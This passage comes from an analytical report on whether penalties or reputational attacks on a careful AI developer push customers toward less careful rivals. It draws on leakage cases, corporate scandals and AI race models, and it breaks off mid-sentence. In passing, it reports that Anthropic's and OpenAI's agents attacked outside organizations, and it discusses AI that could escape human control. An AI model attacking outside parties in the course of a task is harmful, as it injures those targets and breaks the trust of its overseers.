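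The share of 14- to 17-year-olds using e-cigarettes nevertheless fell by half over those two years, from 12% to 6%. Since users of the exempt products quit just as often, the rule probably wasn't the main reason. The rule may have kept some teenagers from starting, which the comparison of existing users can't measure. Kasza and colleagues also point out that young people in England and Canada gave up Juul, the leading cartridge brand, without a similar rule.

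There is some evidence that the substitutes in this case were more harmful. *Health Risks Associated with Adopting New-Generation Disposable Products Among Young Adults* found that young adults who switched to disposables became more dependent on e-cigarettes. The rule therefore pushed people toward a product that was worse for them, as the claim about AI penalties would predict. But people who were becoming more dependent may have been more likely to try a new device, so the device may not have caused all of the increase.

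In July 2020 the FDA did act against disposables, telling the maker of Puff Bar, a popular brand, to withdraw its flavored products. According to *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration enforcement policy on flavored e-cigarettes*, Puff Bar disappeared for a while and then returned with synthetic nicotine, which was outside the agency's authority because it didn't come from tobacco. Congress extended that authority to synthetic nicotine in 2022. Even so, by the end of that year another disposable, Elf Bar, was among the country's five best-selling brands, although the FDA had not authorized any e-cigarette in a fruit or candy flavor. By then, the leakage came from weak enforcement rather than an exemption.

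### Satellites

The closest precedent for the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models is the US government's decision to treat commercial satellites as weapons. In 1998, after American manufacturers helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress moved communications satellites onto the list of munitions whose export the State Department controls. From March 1999, American companies needed a munitions license to sell a satellite abroad, even to an ally. European manufacturers did not need one if they avoided controlled American parts. One of them, now called Thales Alenia Space, advertised satellites as "ITAR-free" (ITAR is the acronym for the US arms-export rules), and Chinese rockets launched several.

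American companies' share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from a little over 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the mid-2000s. The industry blamed the export rules. Buyers disliked the delays and the risk that the US government would refuse a license after they had chosen a supplier, and some presumably stayed with European companies after learning to work with them.

It is hard to say how much of the decline the rules caused. The telecommunications industry crashed soon after they took effect, which reduced orders for the large commercial satellites that American companies were good at selling. European manufacturers had also been improving for years. Companies worldwide order only a few dozen large satellites in a typical year, so a handful of contracts can change market shares considerably. The rules applied to every American manufacturer, so there is no unaffected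 American group for comparison.

Even a large loss of sales would not prove that the policy made anyone less safe. Congress wanted to keep China from getting knowledge useful for building missiles. A European company could win a satellite sale to China without passing on what American engineers knew about rockets. An AI export order could work the same way if the foreign alternatives lacked the ability that worried the government. Anthropic's June tests suggested that rival models had this ability, at least for the technique in Amazon's report.

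The government moved most commercial satellites back to lighter controls in 2014. By then, foreign manufacturers had had 15 years to build customer relationships, compared with 18 days for Anthropic's competitors.

### Carbon pricing

A government that charges factories for their carbon emissions gives an advantage to factories in countries that don't. Economists call the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere leakage, and measure it as a share of the fall in emissions where the charge applies. Their models have mostly predicted leakage of 5–25%. Studies of observed outcomes under the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, have generally found little or no detectable leakage.

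Several things kept carbon leakage low. Steel and cement plants are expensive to build and last for decades, and cement costs a lot to transport relative to its price. For most manufacturers, energy is a small part of total costs. The EU also gave free emission permits to industries that faced foreign competition, and permits were cheap for much of the period. Leakage could still be higher at a higher carbon price, especially over the decades in which companies decide where to build their next plants.

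Carbon is the only one of these cases in which researchers measure leakage in units of the harm itself. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, so total harm falls whenever leakage is below 100%. If Europe cuts 100 tons and leakage is 25%, the world emits 75 tons less. For bank loans or AI subscriptions, leakage below 100% doesn't guarantee less harm, because the business that moves may be more dangerous in its new location.

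### A privacy law that favored large firms

Strict regulation can also help the firms best equipped to comply with it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, made processing personal data more costly and legally risky. It applied to companies of every size handling the data of people in the EU. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how the GDPR affected vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics.

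*Privacy and Market Concentration* examines which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR's enforcement deadline. It reports that within a week, websites had cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

A large vendor can gain market share this way and still lose customers. If the law cuts one vendor from 60 websites to 55 and another from 40 to 30, total use falls by 15%, but the larger vendor's share rises from 60% to about 65%. Unlike the e-cigarette rule, this law reduced the regulated activity and gave established firms a larger share of what remained.

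Johnson and Shriver's *Data minimization & concentration* gives several possible reasons. Visitors may consent more readily to a company they recognize, and large companies have more resources for compliance. Websites may also think that a large vendor offers a better product or is more likely to follow the law. A vendor's compliance matters to websites because they could face legal trouble themselves for sharing visitors' data improperly. Customers who share the legal risk have a reason to choose a careful supplier.

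The largest vendors were not necessarily the most careful. Concentration increased mainly among vendors that use personal data, and a vendor with many lawyers may be good at documenting its compliance without collecting any less data. Large AI developers also differ in how careful they are. Anthropic and OpenAI have the best safety ratings, but xAI, which now belongs to a very large company, has one of the worst. A law that made business customers partly responsible for harm done by the models they buy would probably move business toward developers with good evidence of safety. If a law instead required heavy paperwork and didn't penalize customers for buying unsafe models, it might only move business toward developers with large legal departments.

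### The cases side by side

| Rule | Firms it bound | Firms outside it | Where business went | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank capital, 1998–2007 | 104 banks | 173 foreign branches | About 33% of lost lending went to the branches | Not measured |
| US leveraged lending, 2013 | Mainly large banks | Nonbank lenders | Loans moved to nonbanks | No sign of laxer lending, but nonbanks borrowed more from banks |
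| Age checks, from 2023 | Pornhub and other sites that complied | Sites that ignored the law | About half of the time complying sites lost went to the others | Not measured for minors |
| Flavored e-cigarettes, 2020 | Cartridge makers | Disposable makers | Of young sweet-cartridge users who kept using e-cigarettes, 84% switched to products outside the rule | Higher dependence among young adults who switched to disposables |
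| Satellites, from 1999 | American manufacturers | European manufacturers | Americans lost about 20 points of market share, for disputed reasons | Not measured |
| EU carbon pricing, from 2005 | European plants | Plants elsewhere | Little or no detectable leakage | Lower emissions |
| GDPR, 2018 | Companies using EU residents' data | None in principle | Use fell 15%, and the largest vendors gained share | Not measured |

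The figures in the fourth column aren't directly comparable. The banking figure is a fraction of lost lending, the age-check figure is a fraction of lost time, and the e-cigarette result covers only people who kept using the product. Even so, leakage varies greatly between cases, and the general claim that regulation "just moves the problem elsewhere" is true about half the time.

### How partial leakage can leave harm lower

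The break-even condition derived earlier for AI applies to any industry. If a fraction L of the lost business goes to firms outside the rule, the shift raises total harm only if those firms do more than 1/L times as much harm per unit. At the 33% leakage in British banking, a loan from a foreign branch would have to be at least three times as harmful as one from a regulated bank for the shift to raise total harm. For adult websites, where about half of the lost time went to sites outside the rule, the ratio is about two. When nearly all the lost business moves, as seems to have happened among young users of sweet-flavored cartridges, even a slightly more harmful substitute raises total harm.

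A good rule can reduce harm even when the outside firms exceed that ratio, because it also makes the firms it covers safer. Suppose regulated banks make 100 loans, each with one unit of risk. A new capital requirement leads them to make 6 fewer, and foreign branches make 2 of those instead, at 4 units each. This shift adds 2 units of risk. But if the extra capital makes the remaining 94 loans 5% safer, risk falls by 4.7 units, for a net reduction of 2.7 units.

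Most of these rules differ from the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic mainly because they required new precautions, which could make up for business going elsewhere. The banks had to hold more capital, and the complying websites had to keep children out. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for no new precautions and wanted two existing ones removed. The June export order falls in between because Anthropic added safeguards to get its models back on the market.

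### What predicts high leakage

Customers switch most readily when the rule doesn't cover a close substitute, but which substitutes are close depends on what the rule takes away. E-cigarette users switched to products that still came in flavors, and the Pentagon went to developers that would accept its terms. A penalty aimed at a precaution will tend to send business to developers that lack it. A company that stops using Claude for an ordinary reason such as price or availability mostly wants another capable model, and many already have an OpenAI account. Leakage among these companies would probably be high but not especially dangerous.

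Customers can switch most easily when they have nothing to rebuild. A visitor to an adult website can open another in seconds, while a steel company needs years to replace a plant. Consumers who use AI assistants are much closer to the website visitor, and businesses and government agencies fall in between.

Leakage can stay low even when customers can easily switch, because they may find it just as easy to evade the rule. In the age-check case, three times as many hours stayed on complying sites as moved to noncomplying ones. Italians also used VPNs to get around their country's ban on ChatGPT. But a VPN only helps if the product is still available somewhere, and in June 2026 Anthropic had to turn Fable 5 off worldwide. Large companies and government contractors also can't rely on evasion as individuals do, because they are audited and bound by contracts.

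Weak enforcement worsened leakage for both websites and e-cigarettes. American states had little power over a Czech company, and the FDA could not keep up with makers of disposable e-cigarettes. Governments have more power over AI companies that sell access to closed models, since these companies need paying customers, data centers and often a cloud partner in the same country. Open-weight models are harder to control, but many businesses use them through hosting platforms, which a regulator can inspect much more easily than a file on a private computer.

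When a penalty applies to only one developer, its rivals break no rule by serving its customers, so better enforcement would not reduce the number who switch. In this respect, a penalty on Anthropic is more like the original exemption for disposables than like the violations by websites that ignored the law.

New suppliers can also fill the gap. The e-cigarette market gained 85 brands in three years, and Puff Bar needed only a new source of nicotine to return. Few companies can afford to build a frontier AI model, so a penalty is unlikely to create a new rival at the top of the market within months. Entry is much faster behind the frontier. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the June order, and any hosting company with enough chips can offer a new open-weight model almost immediately. Customers who need the best model will therefore mostly go to developers whose safety records are already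 known, while customers content with a cheaper model may go to developers that no outside group has rated.

On most of these measures, AI services resemble e-cigarettes and websites more than steel or cement, so it is reasonable to expect high leakage from a penalty that lasts long enough for customers to move. However, this predicts only how much business would move, not how careful the new provider would be. The e-cigarette rule did not cover flavored disposables, whereas the most obvious alternative to Anthropic is the developer with the second-best safety rating.

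### Rules that cover the alternatives

A *border adjustment* is meant to reduce leakage by charging imports roughly what domestic producers pay under the rule. The EU has applied one since January 2026 to imports of cement, steel, aluminum and several other products. Importers pay for the carbon emitted in making these products, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. This removes the advantage of moving production to a country with no carbon price for goods sold in Europe, but it doesn't help European factories compete in other markets.

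The EU's AI Act works like an import tax without the charge, because it applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe wherever the developer is based. An actual tax on careless AI would be much harder to design, because customs officials can estimate how much carbon went into a ton of steel, but nobody can yet calculate the expected harm from a million tokens of a chatbot's output. Like an import tax, the Act is of limited use against models that people download for free from developers with no business in Europe.

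Bank regulators have an alternative, which is to cooperate across borders. Under the international Basel III agreement, when one country raises a particular capital requirement on lending within its borders, other countries agree to impose it on their own banks' lending there. This *reciprocity* would close much of the gap that foreign branches used in Britain. Aiyar and colleagues treat the size of that gap as a reason for regulators to coordinate. Reciprocity for AI would require governments to enforce one another's safety rules on their own developers, which they are unlikely to do while they see those developers as a source of national strength.

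Governments can also write a rule that covers every product used for an activity. Massachusetts and New York banned the sale of flavored e-cigarettes without exempting disposables. *Early evidence of flavored tobacco product restrictions in Massachusetts and New York* found that total e-cigarette sales in the shops it tracked fell significantly in both states, while national sales stayed high. In New York, sales of tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes rose, so some buyers switched to the product the state still allowed. Kasza and colleagues caution that surveys still find young people using flavored products in states with broad bans. The sales data don't include online retailers or specialist vape shops, so they may overstate the bans' success.

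Phone makers could apply a version of this approach to age checks. A phone would verify its owner's age once and send the result to any adult website the owner opens. Brown and colleagues note that this would make VPNs much less useful for evasion, because the check would no longer depend on where the user appeared to be. But a website that ignores today's laws could ignore the phone's signal too. A rule that covers the whole activity works only if someone can also enforce it against the least compliant firms.

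An activity-based rule for AI would apply the same test to every model with a given dangerous ability. In June, the government restricted two Claude models over an ability that, according to Anthropic, several other models also had. An activity-based rule would have restricted all of these models or, if officials considered that too disruptive, none of them. Either way, customers couldn't have regained the ability by switching developers. Restricting them all would also have taken away more useful products, which may be why governments often begin with the most prominent company.

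Some penalties have to be uneven because only one company has done something wrong. Regulators can still choose a penalty that gives customers less reason to leave. A fine comes out of the company's profits and leaves its products on sale, whereas a suspension forces every customer to find an alternative. A fine can still drive customers away if the publicity makes them distrust the company.

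## Attacks on a developer's reputation

Critics can drive away a company's customers even when no regulator acts. A scandal or an open letter may convince customers that a developer is careless or dishonest, and the effect on total harm depends on whom they blame. They may move to rivals if they blame only that developer, but if they decide that similar companies are just as bad, those companies lose customers too. The episode could also raise the standard people expect of every developer.

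The table applies these possibilities to the invented market from earlier, in which A is careful, B is nearly as careful, C is much less careful and D stands for open-weight models. Total harm starts at 167 units.

| Effect of the attack | Change in harm |
|---|---|
| A loses 10 points of usage to B, C and D | +11.2 |
| A and B lose 5 points each to C and D | +23 |
| All four lose a tenth of their usage, and nothing replaces it | −16.7 |
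| Nobody switches, but all four cut their harm per unit by 5% | −8.4 |

Harm rises most when distrust spreads from A to B but no further. In that case, about 68% of the lost usage would have to disappear rather than move to another developer for total harm to fall, compared with 53% when only A loses customers.

### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The regulators had not accused BMW or Mercedes-Benz. If buyers had blamed only Volkswagen, those two companies should have gained some of its customers.

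*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the Volkswagen emissions scandal cut the other German manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6% and lowered the value that buyers placed on their cars by an average of $2,057. The study combines a statistical model of what car buyers want with *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares how an affected group and an unaffected group change over the same period.

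That is a very large effect on companies nobody had accused. Buyers seem to have treated German carmakers as a group, and their suspicion had some basis. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had also cheated on diesel emissions. A scandal at one company can therefore give customers information about similar ones.

In AI, a scandal's effect on competitors depends on which developers customers think of as similar, and nobody has measured this. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American companies that sell closed models, and both disclosed in the same month that their agents had attacked outside organizations. If customers came to distrust both and left, they would be leaving the two developers with the best safety ratings. But Anthropic presents itself as different from the rest of the industry. If customers accept that, a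 scandal at Anthropic would damage OpenAI less and might even bring OpenAI business.

### BP's gas stations after the oil spill

In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and leaked about 206 million gallons of oil. A national commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and its contractors. For much of the previous decade, BP had advertised its concern for the environment under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", and people surveyed in 2008 ranked it the greenest of the major oil companies.

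Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, followed about 5,500 gas stations in the eastern and central United States. They compared BP stations with stations in zip codes that had no BP, because the spill might also have affected a BP station's neighbors. They subtracted the wholesale price from the pump price to remove the effect of changing fuel costs. Their sales figures cover only drivers who paid with fleet cards, which organizations give to employees who drive for work.

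Over the five months until BP sealed the well, its stations' prices fell by an average of 1.1 cents a gallon relative to the comparison group, and their fleet sales fell by 4.2%. The price drop was largest in May, at 2.9 cents, or about 18% of a typical station's markup, and the sales drop was largest in June, at 7.5%. Prices recovered after the leak ended, but sales stayed low for at least the rest of the year.

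These are small losses for one of the worst oil spills in history, especially since drivers can easily switch brands. BP stations probably kept some customers by cutting prices. The estimated price drop shrinks to 0.7 cents when the comparison group includes nearby competitors, which suggests that they partly matched BP's cuts. An AI developer with a damaged reputation could also cut its prices so that fewer customers move to less careful rivals, but it would then have less money to spend on safety.

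BP's earlier advertising reduced the drop in its prices. BP may have advertised most where people already liked it, so comparing places with more and less advertising could mislead. The economists therefore used the number of elections held in each area between 2000 and 2008 to isolate the effect of advertising, because political campaigns buy up advertising space and election calendars have nothing to do with what people think of BP. They estimated that an extra $3.6 million of BP advertising in a local media market reduced the price drop by 1.44 cents, enough to cancel the average drop. The advertising had no detectable effect on fleet sales.

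BP's advertising may also have had a longer-lasting benefit. Independent dealers run most gas stations and can change brands when their contracts allow. After the spill, BP's share of stations fell by about 6% in areas that had seen little of its advertising, but did not detectably fall in heavily advertised areas. Barrage and colleagues suggest that the campaign persuaded people to see the spill as bad luck rather than negligence. If so, a company can protect itself by advertising that it is careful, even if it is not.

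### Whether buyers punish hypocrisy

Experiments often show the opposite. *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* (Lewin and Warren, 2024) reports six studies of how people react when a firm's claims about its social responsibility conflict with the news. In the first, 338 university students considered an invented company, Nova, whose record on the environment and human rights had worsened, according to a news organization. In one version Nova admitted this, and in the other it reported improvements. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, the students favored the version that admitted the decline, with an average of 5.01. They also had stronger negative feelings about the version that reported improvements.

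The later studies found that people who saw a firm as hypocritical were more willing to boycott it and less interested in working there. It made little difference whether the firm had hidden its motives or just missed its goals. In the last study, conflicting information did more damage to a firm with high credibility than to one with low credibility, but the less credible firm had worse evaluations to begin with, so a trusted firm can lose more goodwill and still be viewed more favorably.

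In two experiments with 361 and 291 American adults, summarized by the Institute for Public Relations, people reacted more harshly when a company's misconduct was in the same area as its earlier good works. By that logic, a safety failure would hurt Anthropic more than a copyright dispute would.

Evidence also comes from actual purchases. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) combined two experiments with ten years of data on 3,308 firms and concluded that consumers buy less from companies that falsely claim to be responsible.

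The BP results don't necessarily contradict this. Lewin and Warren's participants read the company's claim and the conflicting news together, so they could hardly miss the contradiction. BP's customers had to remember a campaign that had ended two years earlier and decide for themselves what to conclude about the company from the spill. A good reputation probably helps a company while people can blame a failure on bad luck, and hurts it once they conclude that the company misled them. Anthropic's reputation might therefore soften the reaction to an accident, but not to a leaked document showing that it had lied about its precautions.

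Investors seem more forgiving when they expect to make money. Connelly and Trudell, in *Hypocrisy penalty*, scored S&P 500 companies' letters to shareholders for language about virtue, then searched more than half a million news articles for misconduct. After a report of misconduct, share prices fell 1.5% overnight at companies that talked a lot about virtue and 0.4% at the others. But talking about virtue brought no extra penalty for companies that investors expected to perform well.

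### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They write that the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but says Anthropic is the only one that portrays itself as a safety company.

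Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) shows that the release was timed for the share sale. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) lists the organization's charges. According to the organization, Anthropic tells the public that self-improving AI is a danger but tells investors that it is a core advantage. The organization also says that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

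The charge about the promise to pause is the easiest to confirm, although the word "quietly" is unfair. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and Zhu's study of safety frameworks found that Anthropic discloses its revisions better than most developers do.

The lobbying charge is harder to assess because the statement and the announcement describe it differently. A company seeking self-serving regulation wants rules that hurt its competitors, while one that weakens safety bills wants looser rules. Anthropic's record somewhat supports the charge that it weakens safety bills. In 2024 it asked California to remove important parts of SB 1047, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed the much lighter SB 53.

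In its February policy, Anthropic had already responded to the charge of racing by arguing that the weakest developers would set the pace if it stopped alone. Both sides therefore agree that Anthropic is competing to build very powerful AI, but disagree about whether its reasons are good enough.

The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said the signers disagree on most questions but all fear any company that comes to see its own power as good for everyone.

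Some signers have ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. xAI also listed Hendrycks as an adviser when it launched in 2023. These ties don't make the charges false, and most signers have none.

Another signer, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose safety index ranks Anthropic first, with a C+. His position is consistent, because the highest-ranked company can still fall short of being safe enough. But a customer could easily take "not a safe AI company" to mean that other companies are safer. The statement doesn't name a better supplier, so a customer who acts on it has to choose one without guidance.

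### Evidence of an effect

Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest initial offering ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter. The sale's success is weak evidence that investors ignored the statement, because companies normally collect orders for new shares over several weeks and set the price the evening before trading starts. Most buyers had probably decided by 18 November. Connelly and Trudell's method of comparing share prices before and after the news can't be used here, since Anthropic had no public share price until the next day. If investors did ignore the criticism, that would fit the finding that they forgive hypocrisy at companies with good prospects.

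It is too early to see an effect on customers, because Ramp's figures on which American businesses pay for Claude run only to October. The signers urge people to reject Anthropic's "attempt to amass power", but don't explicitly ask anyone to cancel a subscription, unlike the campaigners who called for a boycott of ChatGPT in February. The statement is more likely to affect customers indirectly, for example if a board starts asking why its company chose Claude.

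The effect on recruits could matter more, because experienced researchers are scarce and many of those who join Anthropic care about safety. The clearest example, which predates the statement, is Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He complained that both companies care more about beating competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). In an article published a day earlier, he said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). According to the same article, Anthropic had mostly escaped public resignations of this kind, which had usually been aimed at OpenAI.

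One resignation doesn't show a trend. Better evidence would be the share of researchers with several job offers who chose Anthropic before and after 18 November, along with what the others did instead. A researcher who turns down Anthropic for xAI strengthens a less careful developer, while one who goes to a university or a nonprofit may slow the race slightly. The diversion ratio for researchers could therefore be very different from the one for customers, who mostly want an AI model from some developer.

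### Accusations from officials

Government officials have also accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, meaning that it uses regulation to protect itself from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, the presidential adviser who later criticized the company over Fable 5, wrote that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a wave of state laws that he thought would harm startups.

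Strict rules can favor large companies, as Europe's privacy law did. But SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a few weeks earlier, is a poor example of this because its main duties don't apply to the startups Sacks wanted to protect.

The signers of the November statement also mention self-serving regulation, but many of them want stricter rules than Anthropic has supported, while Sacks wanted fewer rules. Anthropic could satisfy him by no longer supporting regulation, so his criticism penalizes support that most safety advocates consider a form of care. Other developers can avoid this criticism by keeping quiet about the risks of their products.

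Unlike an open letter, an official's criticism also carries a threat of government action. A customer who thinks Sacks is wrong may still avoid Anthropic for fear of what the government will do next. In its October filing for the share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

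### Why activists choose reputable companies

Anthropic's situation is common. In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) used data on corporate boycotts to test whether a good reputation discourages attacks or attracts them. They found that companies with better reputations were more likely to face a boycott, and so were those that had announced more good works in the previous six months.

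King and McDonnell give two reasons why activists target admired companies. A company that claims to be responsible creates expectations, so bad behavior stands out more and does more damage to its image. Activists also want publicity for their cause, and a famous, admired target brings more of it. The November statement fits both explanations, since it singled out Anthropic for its safety claims and was published just before a record share sale.

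The boycott data can be interpreted in more than one way. A company that expects trouble might announce good works to head it off, in which case the threat of a boycott led to the announcements. Sharon Gilad, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, a site where academics recommend recent scholarship, points out that announcements may also be a poor guide to how companies behave, and activists may recognize this.

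Gilad mainly worries that responsible companies are pressed to improve further while irresponsible ones attract little attention and have little reason to change. Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that the worst companies don't always escape attention. In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue that activists target the companies that have given in most readily and those that have resisted most, and leave the ones in the middle alone. AI developers other than Anthropic have also been criticized. OpenAI, for example, has faced a boycott and a lawsuit from California within a year.

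### Should critics spare the more careful developer?

The objection to campaigns like the November one is that they do more harm to a company the more its customers and staff care about safety. Many of Anthropic's do, and the company has made detailed promises that critics can check, so it has more to lose than a developer that promised little. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports Mistral's response to getting an F from the Future of Life Institute. Mistral said that the institute's approach penalizes open-source developers and that Mistral's customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. If criticism moves business or talent from Anthropic to companies that can easily dismiss it, the public may end up less safe.

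Criticism can also encourage the wrong response. A company accused of hypocrisy can behave better, but it can also stop claiming to be good, which is much easier, or make new claims. McDonnell and King describe how companies under attack publicize their good works on other subjects, which dilutes the accusation without answering it. Anthropic could respond to the statement with more safety branding, which is what the signers object to.

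Critics reply that Anthropic is worth pressuring because it might respond. Research discussed by Amer and Bonardi finds that companies are more likely to address activists' complaints when the risk to their reputation is high. This is a good reason to start with a company that depends on its reputation, but such pressure does not always work. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause even though people who had relied on it were bound to object.

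Anthropic's critics also want different things, and because it can't satisfy them all, it can more easily ignore each one. Elmore's group wants development to stop, while Verdon wants it to speed up. After the February policy change, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complained that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to everyday harms such as chatbot errors, and that it was now dropping its "veneer of safety".

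Another argument for the campaign is that Anthropic's reputation makes the whole race more respectable. Researchers who would never work for a reckless company may join one that promises to be careful, and lawmakers may worry less about a dangerous technology when a trusted company is building it. If so, damaging Anthropic's reputation would remove some effort from the race instead of moving it to a competitor. This is plausible for researchers with strong views about safety, such as Coxon, but less plausible for most customers and for investors, who could put their money into another AI company.

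The critics' best argument is that promising never to attack the least bad developer would weaken that developer's incentive to be careful. Anthropic would only have to stay slightly more careful than OpenAI to avoid their attacks, even if both became less careful.

By the same reasoning, criticism is useful only if taking more care makes a developer less likely to be attacked. Suppose an attack costs a developer $1 billion. If taking more care lowers its chance of being attacked from 30% to 20%, the extra care is worth $100 million to the developer. If critics choose their targets by fame, the chance stays at 30% and the extra care doesn't protect it. If announcing its precautions raises the chance from 30% to 40%, being open about them adds $100 million to its expected losses. The developer might still take the precautions, but it would have a reason to keep them secret, and then outsiders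 couldn't check them.

Activists' choice of targets affects companies they never attack. E4S's *Firms, Activist Attacks, and the Forward-Looking Management of Reputational Risks* raises the possibility that environmental groups pick visible companies over the worst polluters. In it, Amer and Bonardi argue that activism changes an industry most when companies improve in advance to avoid an attack. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta expected a campaign over their own weakened promises to pause, like the one against Anthropic, they would have a reason to restore those promises. But the organizers said they singled out Anthropic because it calls itself a safety company, and its rivals can avoid being targeted for that reason by not making that claim.

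## What race models predict

A penalty on one developer can also change how its rivals behave. Once the penalized company is weaker, they may feel safe enough to take more care, or they may speed up to exploit its weakness. This effect is hard to observe because nobody knows how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved if the government had left Anthropic alone. Researchers have instead built race models, in which developers competing to be first trade safety against speed. These models can show which facts decide whether a penalty helps or hurts, but they can't forecast the size of the effect because most of their numbers are invented.

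### The size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* toward the rival. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

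Suppose there are two teams and everyone knows that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to fight for the win as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to

> s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

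We can treat a penalty as a drop in one team's capability. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. A penalty of 0.2 on that team reduces its lead to 0.4 and raises the risk to 60%. The same penalty on the trailing team widens the gap to 0.8 and lowers the risk to 20%. If the leading team were ahead by 1.5, penalizing it by 0.2 would not change the risk.

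In this version, the teams have identical preferences, and the leader is careful only because its lead allows it. The claim about penalties concerns a developer that is careful for its own reasons. To model such a developer, suppose that team A always keeps its safety at 0.7, while team B still chooses the level that serves it best. If A's lead is less than 0.7, B can win by choosing any safety level below 0.7 minus that lead.

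| A's lead over B | Risk if both teams adjust | Risk if A keeps its safety at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 40% | about 90% |
| 0.3 | 70% | about 60% |
| −0.2 (A trails) | 80% | about 10% |
| −0.6 (A trails) | 40% | 0% |

A penalty that cuts A's lead from 0.8 to 0.6 triples the risk in the last column. B can now win, but only by dropping nearly all its precautions. Larger penalties on A bring the risk back down, because B no longer has to skimp on precautions to stay ahead.

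Those reassuring last rows assume that B skimps on safety only because of competition. If B never chose a safety level above 0.5, the risk with B in front would be at least 50%, compared with 30% when A held its large lead. So the risk depends heavily on whether a rival is careless because it is under pressure or because its leaders don't believe in the danger.

Teams can respond to the gap only if they know about it. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is always lower when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, than when teams have that information. When a penalty is widely reported, every rival learns that the leader has become easier to catch.

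### How much the developers differ

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a subsidy, which is close to the reverse of a penalty. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and a government can lower the price of computing power for one of them. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, so a small lead doesn't guarantee victory. The paper compares the effect of subsidizing the more careful developer with the effect of giving its rival the same subsidy.

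The answer depends on what "careful" means. In a race where only the winner can cause a disaster, the careful developer may be the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve. If the two developers disagree strongly, helping the careful one is the better choice, because a rival that thinks safety is trivially easy will spend very little on it, even with more resources. But if the careful developer is only somewhat more worried than its rival, subsidizing it often makes a disaster more likely.

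The result can also reverse if the careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its competitor does. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, it was then better to subsidize the less careful developer. That developer is quicker to sacrifice safety when it falls behind, so easing the pressure on it prevents more damage than easing the pressure on the careful developer, which gives up less safety to keep up even without a subsidy.

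This suggests that a penalty that weakens a slightly more careful developer could sometimes reduce risk, and that punishing a careless one could make it more reckless. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar ratings for technical safety, so a penalty that hurts Anthropic and helps OpenAI might fall into the ambiguous range. A penalty that helps xAI is more worrying. However, making computing power more expensive for one developer isn't exactly the same as making it cheaper for the other, because the total amount they buy changes in opposite directions.

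That total matters too. Suppose all developers are identical and the price of computing power rises for everyone. Safety then improves only if

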